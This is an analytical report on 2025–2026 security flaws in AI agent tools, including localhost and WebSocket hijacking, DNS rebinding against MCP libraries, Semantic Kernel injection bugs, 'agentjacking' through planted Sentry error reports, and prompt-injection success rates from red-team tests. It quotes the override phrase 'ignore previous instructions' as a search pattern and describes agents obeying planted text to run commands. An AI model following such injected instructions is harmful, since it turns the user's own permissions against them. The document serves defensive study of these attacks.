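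OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws, dates the public record of the Inspector flaw to 13 June 2025. The second AutoGen Studio pre-release came out 40 days later and also took a command from the request without checking for a login. AutoGen Studio did have an Origin check, which is half of Anthropic's fix for Inspector. AutoGen Studio's designers may have written the MCP code before they could have heard about the Inspector flaw, but a public example of the mistake, with a working fix, was available for most of the time that their code was vulnerable.

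Two more cases followed in early 2026, both in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their messages, calendars and files. The security company DepthFirst found the first in late January. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, a malicious website could obtain the token that proved a user had logged in, and then control the agent. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, shortly before it became public.

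Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, described a flaw that could put users at risk even if they had set a password. OpenClaw limited wrong password guesses from other machines but not from localhost, the user's own machine, and it approved new local devices without asking the user. A script on a web page could therefore guess a weak password and take over the agent, along with any device connected to it. A long random token, which OpenClaw also offered, would have been far harder to guess. The developers fixed the flaw within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25.

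The nearest match to AutoJack in date and design is a flaw in Cline, an open-source coding agent. Layani (2026) published it in *Cross the Cline* on 7 May, six weeks before Microsoft's post. Cline's task board, Kanban, runs a local service that accepted WebSocket connections from any web page without checking their Origin or requiring a login. A website could read the developer's file locations and chat history. It could also send instructions to a running agent, which would treat them as the developer's own and could run commands.

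GitLab's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026) lists this flaw under the same two weakness categories that Microsoft gave for AutoJack's Origin check and skipped login. Layani gave Kanban 0.1.66 as the fixed version, but in June GitLab still listed no solution for the main Cline package. The most likely explanation is that they were tracking different packages, since the faulty code was in Kanban. A developer whose security scanner relied on GitLab's entry might have kept getting warnings after installing the fix.

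### The same omission in MCP libraries

Many developers take the code that accepts connections from a library, so a check missing from the library can be missing from every tool built on it. In 2026 researchers found such checks missing from MCP libraries for four programming languages.

The flaw in the official library for Rust (CVE-2026-42559) involved the Host label, which names the site a browser is trying to reach. In an old trick called DNS rebinding, an attacker makes a website's name point to the visitor's own computer, so the browser treats a local service as part of the attacker's site. A service on localhost should therefore refuse requests addressed to any other name. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42559 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the library did not check the Host label before version 1.4.0, so a public website could send requests to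 an MCP server on the visitor's machine. The damage depended on what that server could do.

The library's developers had been told about this risk. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42559*, dated 6 May 2026, describes the omission as violating the MCP specification's security guidance. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-42559* listed no known attacks when the flaw became public.

The Python library had a flaw even closer to AutoJack's. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) describes a WebSocket component that accepted connections without checking the Host or Origin header, although the library already checked both for other kinds of connection. Snyk's *Missing Origin Validation in WebSockets Affecting mcp package* (2026) credits five people with the discovery, which became public on 16 July. The flaw probably affected few developers, because the component was obsolete, had never been part of the MCP specification, and worked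 only if a developer connected it by hand.

Version 1.28.1 of the Python library added the missing check but left it off by default, so developers who update must still turn it on. (Version 2 removes the component.) Google made a similar choice in its MCP Toolbox. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-11624*, version 0.25.0 added a way for users to list the permitted hosts, but by default it still allows every host and prints a warning. Google did this to avoid breaking existing installations, which is understandable, but it leaves the decision to users who may never have heard of the problem.

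Later advisories reported similar flaws in two more libraries. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an advisory of 30 July about the MCP library for Ruby, which checked neither label. On 27 August, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-81092* (2026) about mcp-go, a library for the Go language. Tools built on mcp-go offered functions on the assumption that only local software could connect. Version 0.56.0 of mcp-go rejects requests that address a local service by a non-local name.

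Many programmers left out a check that the specification asks for, possibly because each assumed somebody else would do it. A library's author can reasonably expect the developer of the finished tool to decide who may connect, while the developer expects the library to be safe. AutoGen Studio's login failed in much the same way inside a single program, because one component relied on another to run the check and the other never ran it.

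### Semantic Kernel and the model's output

On 7 May 2026, the day of the Cline disclosure, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its other framework for building agents. Both flaws required the attacker's text to go through the model, and neither involved a web page contacting a local service. The Semantic Kernel and AutoJack demonstrations both ended with a calculator on the screen, but this difference in method makes the attacks less alike than The Hacker News later suggested when it wrote that the Semantic Kernel research had made a "similar localhost argument".

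In Semantic Kernel, the model names a function and the values to give it, and the framework calls it. Microsoft's researchers built an agent that searched for hotels. If a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model requested a search with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel then put the city's name into a line of Python code and ran that line to filter the list of hotels. An attacker who could influence what the model read could get it to supply code instead of a city name (CVE-2026-26030).

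Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated this danger with a check that rejected a list of forbidden terms. The researchers got past it using terms that weren't on the list. In version 1.39.4 the developers mostly reversed the approach, so that the filter accepts only a few harmless operations. The flaw affected agents that used one kind of search store with its default settings.

The other flaw (CVE-2026-25592) was in Semantic Kernel's sandbox feature, which could run an agent's code in an isolated environment on a remote machine so that bad code couldn't touch the computer where the agent ran. A helper function copied files out of the sandbox. The developers had accidentally labelled it as a tool the model could use, and it could save a file anywhere. Hidden instructions could have led the agent to place a harmful program where Windows would run it at the next sign-in. Version 1.71.0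 stopped the model from using the function and restricted where the function could save files.

Both attacks depended on the model following the planted instruction, whereas in AutoJack the script ran as soon as the page loaded. Microsoft still blamed the framework, reasoning that the model was doing its job when it turned text into function calls. The repairs support this view, because they limited what the model's output could do without changing the model itself.

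### Agentjacking

Tenet Security, which specialises in protecting AI agents, coined the term "agentjacking" for planting instructions in the output of tools that coding agents trust. Despite the similar name, it is a different attack from AutoJack, though both became public in June 2026.

Tenet's example used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Anyone can submit a report because the submission key is public by design. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Tenet sent a fake report containing a command, laid out to look like Sentry's own advice for fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent fetched the report through MCP and ran the command with the developer's permissions. The attack worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, in 85% of controlled tests.

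The attack worked because the agent, which already had permission to read the reports and run commands, treated a stranger's text as guidance. No script ran in a browser, and no stranger connected to a local service. Tenet called this a "new class of attack". Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* compared it to indirect prompt injection, which seems a fair description.

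Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations whose keys accepted planted reports. These are possible targets, not victims. An organisation is at risk only if its developers connect a coding agent to Sentry and let the agent run commands.

The biggest practical difference from AutoJack is the repair. After Tenet reported the attack on 3 June, Sentry acknowledged the problem but made no fundamental repair, calling it "technically not defensible", and only added a filter for one specific piece of text. Sentry has a point, although The Next Web presented this as a refusal to take responsibility. Sentry's customers want error reports from strangers' devices, because that is where the errors happen, and these reports can contain almost any text. AutoGen Studio had no comparable reason to let a web page choose a program.

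### Cases after AutoJack

*Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, August 2026) described three flaws in Paperclip, an open-source platform for managing large numbers of AI agents. The one that resembles AutoJack affected developers who ran Paperclip on their own computers, where it treated every request that arrived over loopback as coming from an administrator. A web page could use DNS rebinding to send such requests, add an agent and start it. An agent's settings can name a program to run, so the attacker could choose the program.

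Layani identified the failed assumption as "Localhost means the local user" and argued that an agent's settings file should be treated as code. That argument applies equally to AutoGen Studio, which accepted the name of a program as an ordinary setting. Mascellino (2026), in *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands*, reported that version 0.3.1 fixed the localhost flaw by checking the name each request was addressed to.

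The most severe of the three flaws affected Paperclip servers that accepted sign-ups from anyone. A stranger could create an account, approve their own request for greater powers and then run programs on the server. This flaw had little to do with localhost. SC Media used the word "exploited" in its headline about the flaw, but the article described no attack on a real user.

Later in August, *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) showed that one visit to a web page could give an attacker control of the local model server behind an agent set up with NVIDIA's NemoClaw. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* reported that NVIDIA classified the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function, the category Microsoft had used for AutoGen Studio's skipped login.

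*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four recent pieces of research, including a July case from Manifold Security involving Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started certain tasks when it registered a click, but did not check that a person had clicked. Another browser extension could fake the click and have the assistant read the user's email. As with AutoJack, the software did not check that its user wanted the action. But here the victim must first install a malicious extension, which is a much bigger step than opening a web page.

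### The cases side by side

| Case | Entry point | Need to persuade the model | Missing check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Inspector, 2025 | Page in a person's browser | No | Login and Origin | Attacker's program runs |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Page in a person's browser | No, to gain control of the agent | Limit on local password guesses; approval of new devices | Attacker controls the agent |
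| Cline Kanban, May 2026 | Page in a person's browser | Hardly: the text arrives as the user's own | Login and Origin | Data leaks; agent runs commands |
| MCP library for Rust, May 2026 | Page in a person's browser | No | Host | Page can use the server's tools |
| Semantic Kernel search, May 2026 | Text the model reads | Yes | Safe handling of the model's output | Attacker's program runs |
| Semantic Kernel file copying, May 2026 | Text the model reads | Yes | Limits on the tool and on where it saves files | Attacker's file lands on the computer |
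| Agentjacking, June 2026 | Error report the model reads | Yes | None that Sentry could easily add | Agent runs attacker's command |
| AutoJack, June 2026 | Page in an agent's browser | No, once the page is open | Login; list of permitted programs | Calculator opens |
| Paperclip local mode, August 2026 | Page in a person's browser | No | Login and Host | Attacker's program runs |

AutoJack has more in common with MCP Inspector, a tool that contains no AI model, than with agentjacking. It is the only case in the table where the service had an Origin check and a web page still got past it. Lumelsky wrote that adding this check to Inspector completely blocked attacks from public websites. Microsoft suggested that an agent's browser could routinely pass such checks. If so, several of these repairs would protect people better than they protect agents, but none of the other cases provides evidence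 of that.

### Old mistakes or a new kind of risk?

Some security experts see little new in these flaws. Layani, who reported the Cline flaw, said in TechNadu's *How a Cline Vulnerability Exposed a Growing AI Agent Security Gap* that the attack was "built from old parts", since researchers had known for years about both hostile WebSocket connections and local services with no login. Eli Ainhorn of the security firm Noma Labs told SC Media that attackers of agent platforms rely on "basic design flaws". Microsoft also wrote that feeding untrusted data into risky operations "isn't entirely new", and compared Semantic Kernel's problems to early websites that passed visitors' text straight to a database.

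The fixes are the strongest evidence for this reading, because a competent web developer could have suggested any of them without knowing anything about AI. Anthropic protected Inspector with a session token, and Lumelsky pointed out that Jupyter, a widely used tool for running code in a browser, already did the same. The fixes for the MCP libraries check a label against a list.

After investigating OpenClaw in February, MITRE (2026) wrote that AI-first systems introduce "entirely new exploit execution paths" outside traditional security models. It argued that the most dangerous attacks may not need low-level bugs, because attackers can turn an agent's normal features and autonomy against its owner.

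MITRE's four cases only partly support this. In one, the security company HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page that made OpenClaw run a script, which then planted lasting instructions so that the agent kept taking orders from a remote server. In another, an add-on for OpenClaw contained a hidden prompt that led the agent to run harmful code. Both attacks probably require a model that acts on what it reads. Of the other two, one began with control panels that people had left open to the internet, and the other with a web page that sent requests in the user's name, which is a standard web security problem. MITRE also counted seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw, but then wrote that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere, so "new" may have meant new to MITRE's catalogue.

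Layani's position is somewhere between the two. He told TechNadu that the new element was the "sheer amount of power" held by whatever is at the other end of the connection. This fits OpenClaw, where a single weak password could expose someone's messages, files and connected devices. It fits AutoJack less well, because a local tool that could launch programs would have been just as dangerous without AI.

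Agentjacking is the strongest evidence that the risk is new, as Microsoft's comparison with early websites helps to show. Web developers largely solved the database problem by sending the visitor's text separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. Current models have no equally reliable way to separate information from instructions. Semantic Kernel's developers could get around this by limiting what the model's output could do. That is much harder for a coding agent, because its users want it to read unfamiliar text and run commands.

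Both readings are right, but about different cases. The localhost flaws, including most of AutoJack, are familiar web errors in products that developers built quickly and gave a lot of power. Attacks that go through the model are harder to classify, though agentjacking is new at least in that nobody has an ordinary fix for it. The claim specific to AutoJack is that an agent creates a new danger by letting a stranger's page reach a trusted local service. This is plausible, but only one demonstration supports it.

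### How far published cases can be trusted as a sample

Oasis Security's researchers found four of the localhost flaws: the February one in OpenClaw, and those in Cline, Paperclip and NemoClaw. In *Cline Kanban WebSocket Hijack*, the company wrote, "This is not a bug in one tool. It's a pattern." The cases support that claim. But Oasis sells software for controlling what agents can access, and it promoted that software in its posts on OpenClaw and Cline, so it has a commercial reason to look for such patterns and describe them broadly.

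Researchers also tend to look for flaws where others have just found them. Once one MCP library turned out to lack a check, looking for the same gap in the others was an obvious next step, which may explain why several reports appeared within four months. People rarely publish posts about tools they tested and found safe. These cases show that the mistake recurs, including in software from Anthropic, Microsoft and NVIDIA, but not what share of agent tools have it.

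Some flaws are missing from the sample too. AutoJack apparently has no CVE number, so a count based on CVE records would have missed it. Microsoft wrote in May that it had found structurally similar flaws in other companies' widely used frameworks, and it withheld the details until later posts.

The sources on these localhost flaws report no attacks on real users, but some of the official records are weak evidence of this. For the Python library, MITRE's *CVE-2026-59950* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none", but CISA entered it on 17 July, one day after the flaw became public. Mascellino noted that attackers exploited a bug in Langflow, another agent platform, within 20 hours. But attackers can also take months, and an assessment made on the first day would not include those later attacks.

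## How often web pages hijack agents, in tests and in real attacks

There appears to be no public report of an AutoJack attack on a real user. TechRadar's headline was in the present tense, but the article was about flaws that Microsoft had already repaired. The article also blurred how the attack works by saying that the agent "would be told to download and run malicious code", which describes a prompt injection, whereas AutoJack relies on a page's script.

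Researchers have often measured how frequently hidden text on a web page gets a model to do something. There seems to be no published figure for a different rate, which is how frequently a page's script gets through to a program on the agent's computer.

### What "none reported" means

The Hacker News wrote that Microsoft "reported no exploitation in the wild". This is a weaker claim than saying Microsoft looked for attacks and found none. The lack of reports is strong evidence that there were no attacks only if an attack would probably have become known.

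A lack of published attacks is decent evidence against a large campaign but poor evidence against a few isolated cases. Suppose somebody notices and publishes one successful attack in ten. The chance that five attacks would all stay hidden is then about 59% (0.9^5), while the chance for fifty attacks is only about 0.5%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the general point holds for any plausible value.

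The chance of noticing an AutoJack attack may well be low, because the agent's browser has no visible window and AutoGen Studio starts other programs as part of its normal work. Microsoft says its endpoint security software can catch the kind of behaviour seen in the last step, when a Python or Node process starts an unexpected program. That helps more on a company computer where someone reads the alerts than on a hobbyist's laptop.

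Another, simpler explanation for the lack of reported attacks is that few people had the vulnerable code and ran a browsing agent alongside it. An attacker who planted a hostile page would have waited a long time for one of them to visit. There were probably no attacks, or very few, but the absence of reports doesn't prove that.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks at release, have the most detailed figures on browsing agents and hidden instructions.

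Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, reports a test of the model in 110 browser environments. Each contained an attack by professional red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The model faced each attack ten times, for 1,100 attempts in all. Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encountered the attack, either in a screenshot or in the text of a page. A program then checked whether the model had carried out the hidden instruction.

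Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded against Fable 5.1, spread over 10 environments. None succeeded with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which flags suspicious text and blocks dangerous actions.

The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes an earlier version of the test, in which Anthropic used 129 environments, again with ten attempts each. In November 2025, Anthropic ran an automated attacker that had 100 attempts at each environment and adapted as it went. Each result is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

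| Test | Model | Success without safeguards | Success with strongest safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| July 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% |
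| September 2026 | Opus 5 | 2.09% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 0% |

(The July and September figures are for models that reason before they answer.)

Rates from different tests aren't comparable, so the table doesn't show a trend over time. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 but has almost four times its rate, most likely because the July attacks were better. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. In the July test, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 about an eighth as often as against Opus 4.8.

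Newer or more capable models aren't always more resistant. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 did better than any other model in both the July and September tests. Anthropic's filters against misuse also made Fable 5.1 easier for a web page to hijack. When a filter suspects that a request involves hacking or biology, it passes the request to an older model, and these handoffs accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Opus 4.8 handled about 11% of attempts, and 20 of those succeeded, roughly one in six. When no older model was involved, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded.

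### How much weight a zero can bear

After the July test, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the zero result might mean the problem was solved, but it also cited OpenAI's admission in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

If an event doesn't happen in *n* independent trials, the standard upper limit on its true rate is about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). For Fable 5.1's 1,100 attempts, that is about 0.27%. But ten attempts at the same environment are hardly independent, and if the 110 environments count as the trials instead, the limit is about 2.7% of environments. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

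Red teamers developed the September attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on later models. The attacks still worked on those models without safeguards, so they weren't outdated. But nobody in that test had the chance to study Fable 5.1 with auto mode on and look for a way round it.

In coding-agent tests published in Anthropic's September system card, attacks succeeded far more often when the attacker was better trained. Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and tested it on the same model and scenarios. This version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and in all 40 scenarios. Opus 5 passed some requests to an older model, but the stronger attacker also succeeded against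 Opus 5 itself. With Anthropic's filter for injected text switched on, the stronger attacker's success rate fell to 18.21%.

Anthropic reasonably calls this a "highly permissive threat model", since the attacker practised on the same scenarios it was tested on. These were also coding agents, which do different work from a browsing agent. But the result came less than two months after The Decoder's article, and it's a good reason not to assume that a model that resisted every attack in one set will resist others.

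Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card of 5 February 2026 for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some of the scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. An attacker who controls one web page may not get many attempts at the same agent, but one who can plant text on thousands of pages or send thousands of emails gets many attempts across different people's agents.

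### Models from other developers

VentureBeat reported in February that only one AI developer was publishing numbers of this kind. The closest thing to a comparison across companies is a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack AI models. It picked 1,804 entries that worked on more than one model, covering 37 scenarios. An attack succeeds if it gets the agent to do something harmful that the agent can't undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money.

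In the September system card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 1.0% of the time and against Opus 5 4.8% of the time. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison, which is a reason for some caution, but Gray Swan ran the tests, and the conditions didn't obviously favour Claude. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against injection, while other companies' models may have had theirs. The benchmark covers coding, software tool use and control of a computer's graphical interface, but has no separate category for browsing.

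The spread matters for AutoGen because people who build their own agents choose the model. They may also lack the safeguards in the table's last column. Anthropic measured auto mode inside its own product, Claude Cowork, so a developer who connects a model to Microsoft's browsing agent, as the researchers did for their summariser, will probably get results closer to those in the column without safeguards.

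None of these results cover the latest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November.

### Attacks copied from real web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues (2026) tested hidden instructions that people had actually put on web pages, rather than attacks that red teamers had written to succeed. They collected thousands of these instructions from public sites, then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages, the same task as in Microsoft's demonstration.

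The models mostly ignored the instructions. Smaller models that received the page as plain text followed them most often, at a rate of 8%. When the researchers kept the page's structure, so that a model could tell a heading from a hidden comment, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The people who wrote the instructions could not adapt them to the models in the test, and many had probably never tried them on any model. The low rates are therefore a fair estimate of the danger from the web at the time of the test, but not of how often a skilled attacker could succeed.

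### How these rates apply to AutoJack

All these tests measure whether a model obeys text, which AutoJack's script did not need it to do.

The rates are relevant to the earlier step of getting the agent to the hostile page, if the attacker uses a hidden instruction to do it. A model that resists injection will refuse some of these instructions. But the published rates may understate the risk, because the tests mostly count harmful outcomes such as stolen data. An instruction like "See this page for the full figures" looks harmless, and browsing agents are meant to follow links. It could work more often than an instruction to forward someone's email, although nobody seems to have published a test of this.

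### The chance of meeting a hostile page

Opening many pages raises the risk even if hostile pages are rare. Suppose that 1 page in 10,000 is hostile and that an agent opens 1,000 pages, each chosen independently. Each page has a 0.9999 chance of being safe, so the chance that all 1,000 are safe is 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905. The agent therefore has about a 9.5% chance of opening at least one hostile page. That chance is about 1% for 100 pages and about 63% for 10,000.

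The chance of harm from a hostile page depends heavily on the type of attack. If the hostile pages rely on hidden text, and the agent obeys it 2.64% of the time, as Fable 5.1 did without safeguards, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is only about 0.26%. If they rely on a script, the chance depends on whether the computer is running a local service that the script can use, not on the model's resistance. For most people and most services, the chance of that is close to zero. For a developer with an affected build of AutoGen Studio, the chance of harm might have been most of the 9.5% chance of meeting a hostile page, depending on how the page passed the Origin check, which is unresolved.

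Real browsing doesn't fit the assumption of independence very well. Hostile pages cluster on particular sites, so many agents will never visit one while a few will visit several. Attackers also choose their victims, so someone who receives a link from an attacker faces a risk unrelated to that of the average web page.

### Hidden instructions on public web pages

The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented. Khodayari and colleagues measured how common pages with hidden instructions are, though they did not measure hostile scripts. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". That half held 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). The search produced 27,860 candidates. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so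 the researchers checked the matches, some in groups and some individually, and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages.

That is about 1 page in 124,000. Using this rate instead of the invented one, an agent that opened 1,000 random pages would have about a 0.8% chance of encountering an injected instruction of any kind.

Few of those instructions would do much damage. In the researchers' full collection, 54 templates account for 95% of the cases, and the most common is an instruction to return random numbers. Others are requests for a story or an editorial. Site owners wrote thousands of the instructions to keep AI systems from using their content or to find out whether a visitor is a bot, and about 1,500 are meant to improve somebody's reputation.

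The sites' own operators were responsible for about 81% of the instructions in the archive. Microsoft had suggested comments as one route for AutoJack, but only 220 of the instructions, or 1.8%, were in comments and other posts by users.

About 70% of the instructions are in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. An agent that works from a screenshot and the readable text would probably never receive most of them.

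Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results in April 2026. It looked for well-known phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether each match was out of place on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand. It too found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and notices meant to keep AI agents away. A small number of pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and several contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods from published research.

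The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not give the number of pages, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

Two examples in these surveys resemble the first step of AutoJack, sending the agent to another page. Khodayari and colleagues found a template, on 359 pages of one host, that tells the AI system to send its user to a different site. Google found an instruction that lures AI systems to a page that never stops loading, apparently to waste their time. In Google's example, as in AutoJack, the text only brings the agent to the page, and the page does the harm.

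Both surveys probably undercount hidden instructions, because a search for known phrases misses new ones and, as Google noted, the archive leaves out most social media. The bigger limitation for AutoJack is that both teams searched for text addressed to AI models, so they would have missed a page like Microsoft's.

### From planted instructions to successful attacks

Security companies and news sites have described much the same evidence in stronger terms. AI News (2026), reporting Google's findings, claimed that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". Google had found the instructions on the pages but had not reported that any company's agent followed them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covered the Google study and one from the security company Forcepoint, described the web as "slowly but surely filling up" with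 traps for AI agents, though these are still rare, at 1 page in 124,000.

*Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, reports that the group's researchers have observed web-based injection in real use, including for fraud. According to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, Unit 42 published its findings on 3 March 2026 and documented 22 techniques. These findings are better evidence of criminal intent than a collection of pranks would be. But "attack" can mean either an attempt or a success, and an attacker can put an instruction on a live website without any agent ever obeying it.

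The word "attack" is also used for research. The Next Web titled Constantin's July round-up "four July attacks", though it covered four research teams demonstrating weaknesses.

Confirmed cases of outsiders turning an organisation's own AI agent against it are much harder to find. The most prominent candidate is the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. According to a November report in Futurism, Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI.

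So there is a real danger that an intruder will use an organisation's own AI tool, but the theft is weak evidence about hostile web pages. Attackers who spend months working their way into a company can reach its tools in ways that a stranger with a website can't.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a marked rise since September in attacks by people who use AI agents as tools. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that these attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. Nobody had hijacked their agents, which were doing what their operators wanted. Counting such attacks as evidence for AutoJack would make hijacking by web pages look far more common than anyone has shown it to be.

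### Why tests and field reports differ

A trained attacker can hijack a coding agent in most of its attempts, while surveys of the web mostly find pranks, and few victims have been confirmed. Much of this gap comes from what each method counts. In Anthropic's browser test, the model faces an attack every time. An agent that opened a million random pages from the October 2025 archive would encounter about eight with hidden instructions. Even at the highest compliance rate Khodayari and colleagues measured, it would on average follow the instructions on fewer than one of those pages, and the result might well be harmless, such as a list of random numbers.

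Testers also have advantages that criminals lack, because they know which model they are facing and can try again without consequences. Anthropic argues in the system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 that real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody will notice. This is a good argument for an agent inside a company's private systems, but a weaker one for a popular product or an open-source tool like AutoGen, because an attacker can install a copy and practise on it in private.

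Google thinks attackers have held back because injection was difficult, hijacked agents often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably, and there were easier ways to steal things. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers automate more of their work. The 32% increase fits that forecast, but a three-month change is weak evidence for it.

The gap may also exist partly because field reports miss some attacks. In a test, a program checks whether the injection worked. In real use, an agent that obeys a hidden instruction leaves a record of visiting a page or sending a message from its user's account, just as it does in ordinary work. An investigator may find the stolen data but not the instruction that caused the theft, especially if the attacker has since removed it from the page. A company that does find the instruction has little reason to publish the details.

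Nobody knows how many attacks are missed in this way. The surveys give a rough measure of how many hidden instructions are on public pages, but no such measure exists for AutoJack. Getting one would require searching the scripts on public pages for any that try to contact services on the visitor's own computer.

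## Defences and the step each one stops

AutoJack takes several steps to get from a web page to a running program, and a different defence applies at each one. In June, Microsoft recommended a defence for almost every step. The table shows how each type of defence would have affected the calculator test.

| Step | Defence | Effect on the calculator test |
|---|---|---|
| A user or hidden text sends the agent to a page | Filter for injected instructions | None, because a user supplied the address |
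| The agent opens the page | Limits on which sites it can visit | Blocks the page only if the rules exclude its address |
| The page's script contacts a local service | Browser permission for local connections | Probably blocks it in a current browser, if the page came from a public address |
| The service accepts the connection | Login | Blocks it, if the login covers MCP connections |
| The service starts a program | List of permitted programs | Blocks the calculator |
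| The program runs with the developer's permissions | Separate account, container or virtual machine | Prevents or limits the damage, depending on what is isolated |

### Filtering injected instructions

Microsoft acknowledges that its Prompt Shields filter may catch hidden text that steers an agent towards a hostile page, but that the filter does not stop the page's script. The filter can also alert a company's security staff through Defender for Cloud.

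The calculator test contained no hidden instruction for a filter to find or the model to refuse. The model could have declined to open a suspicious link, but it would have had to judge the page by its address. So a model that resists every injection in a test, as some of Anthropic's did with safeguards on, could still load an AutoJack page every time.

Microsoft also recommends two tools, AI Red Teaming Agent and the open-source PyRIT, that automatically test a developer's agent with prompt injections and similar attacks. An agent could pass all these tests and still be exposed to AutoJack.

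Filters are still useful against attacks that go through the model, such as agentjacking. However, they add a check on everything the agent reads and probably raise some false alarms. Many of the suspicious phrases that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from articles about prompt injection, which a user might reasonably ask an agent to summarise.

### Limiting which sites the agent opens

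Microsoft's Network Protection and Web Content Filtering block sites known to be malicious. Once a company has identified an attacker's site, it can also add the address itself to block the site on all its computers. These tools do little against a site that nobody has reported yet, and attackers can easily register new ones.

Microsoft also says the block works on a headless browser only if the browser's traffic passes through the part of the operating system that Network Protection inspects. Developers should therefore test the block in the agent's browser, since it may not work there even if it works in their own.

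A list of approved sites is much stricter, because an attacker would have to get a script onto one of them. The list should apply to everything the browser loads, since many pages include scripts from advertisers and other outside companies. This would suit an agent that only reads one company's documentation, but it wouldn't work for a general summariser, which people use for links they haven't seen before.

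The simplest defence, which Microsoft advises, is to avoid running AutoGen Studio on the same machine as an agent that browses untrusted pages. A developer with only one computer could close AutoGen Studio before starting the agent, which is a minor inconvenience.

### Blocking web pages from local services

Browsers have recently begun to restrict the kind of connection that AutoJack used. The draft specification for this change, WICG's *Local Network Access*, says that browsers had made little progress in separating public sites from private networks, although the distinction between public and private addresses is more than two decades old.

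MDN's *Local network access*, a guide for web developers, explains how the restriction works. The browser sorts addresses into three groups: public addresses, which anyone on the internet can reach; local addresses, such as a printer on the same network; and loopback addresses, which belong to the computer itself. The browser asks the user for permission if a page from a public address tries to contact a local or loopback address, or if a page from a local address tries to contact a loopback address. Pages loaded over an unencrypted connection can't get permission.

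A local service has to carry out an Origin check itself, but the browser enforces this permission, so it can protect services whose developers never considered hostile web pages.

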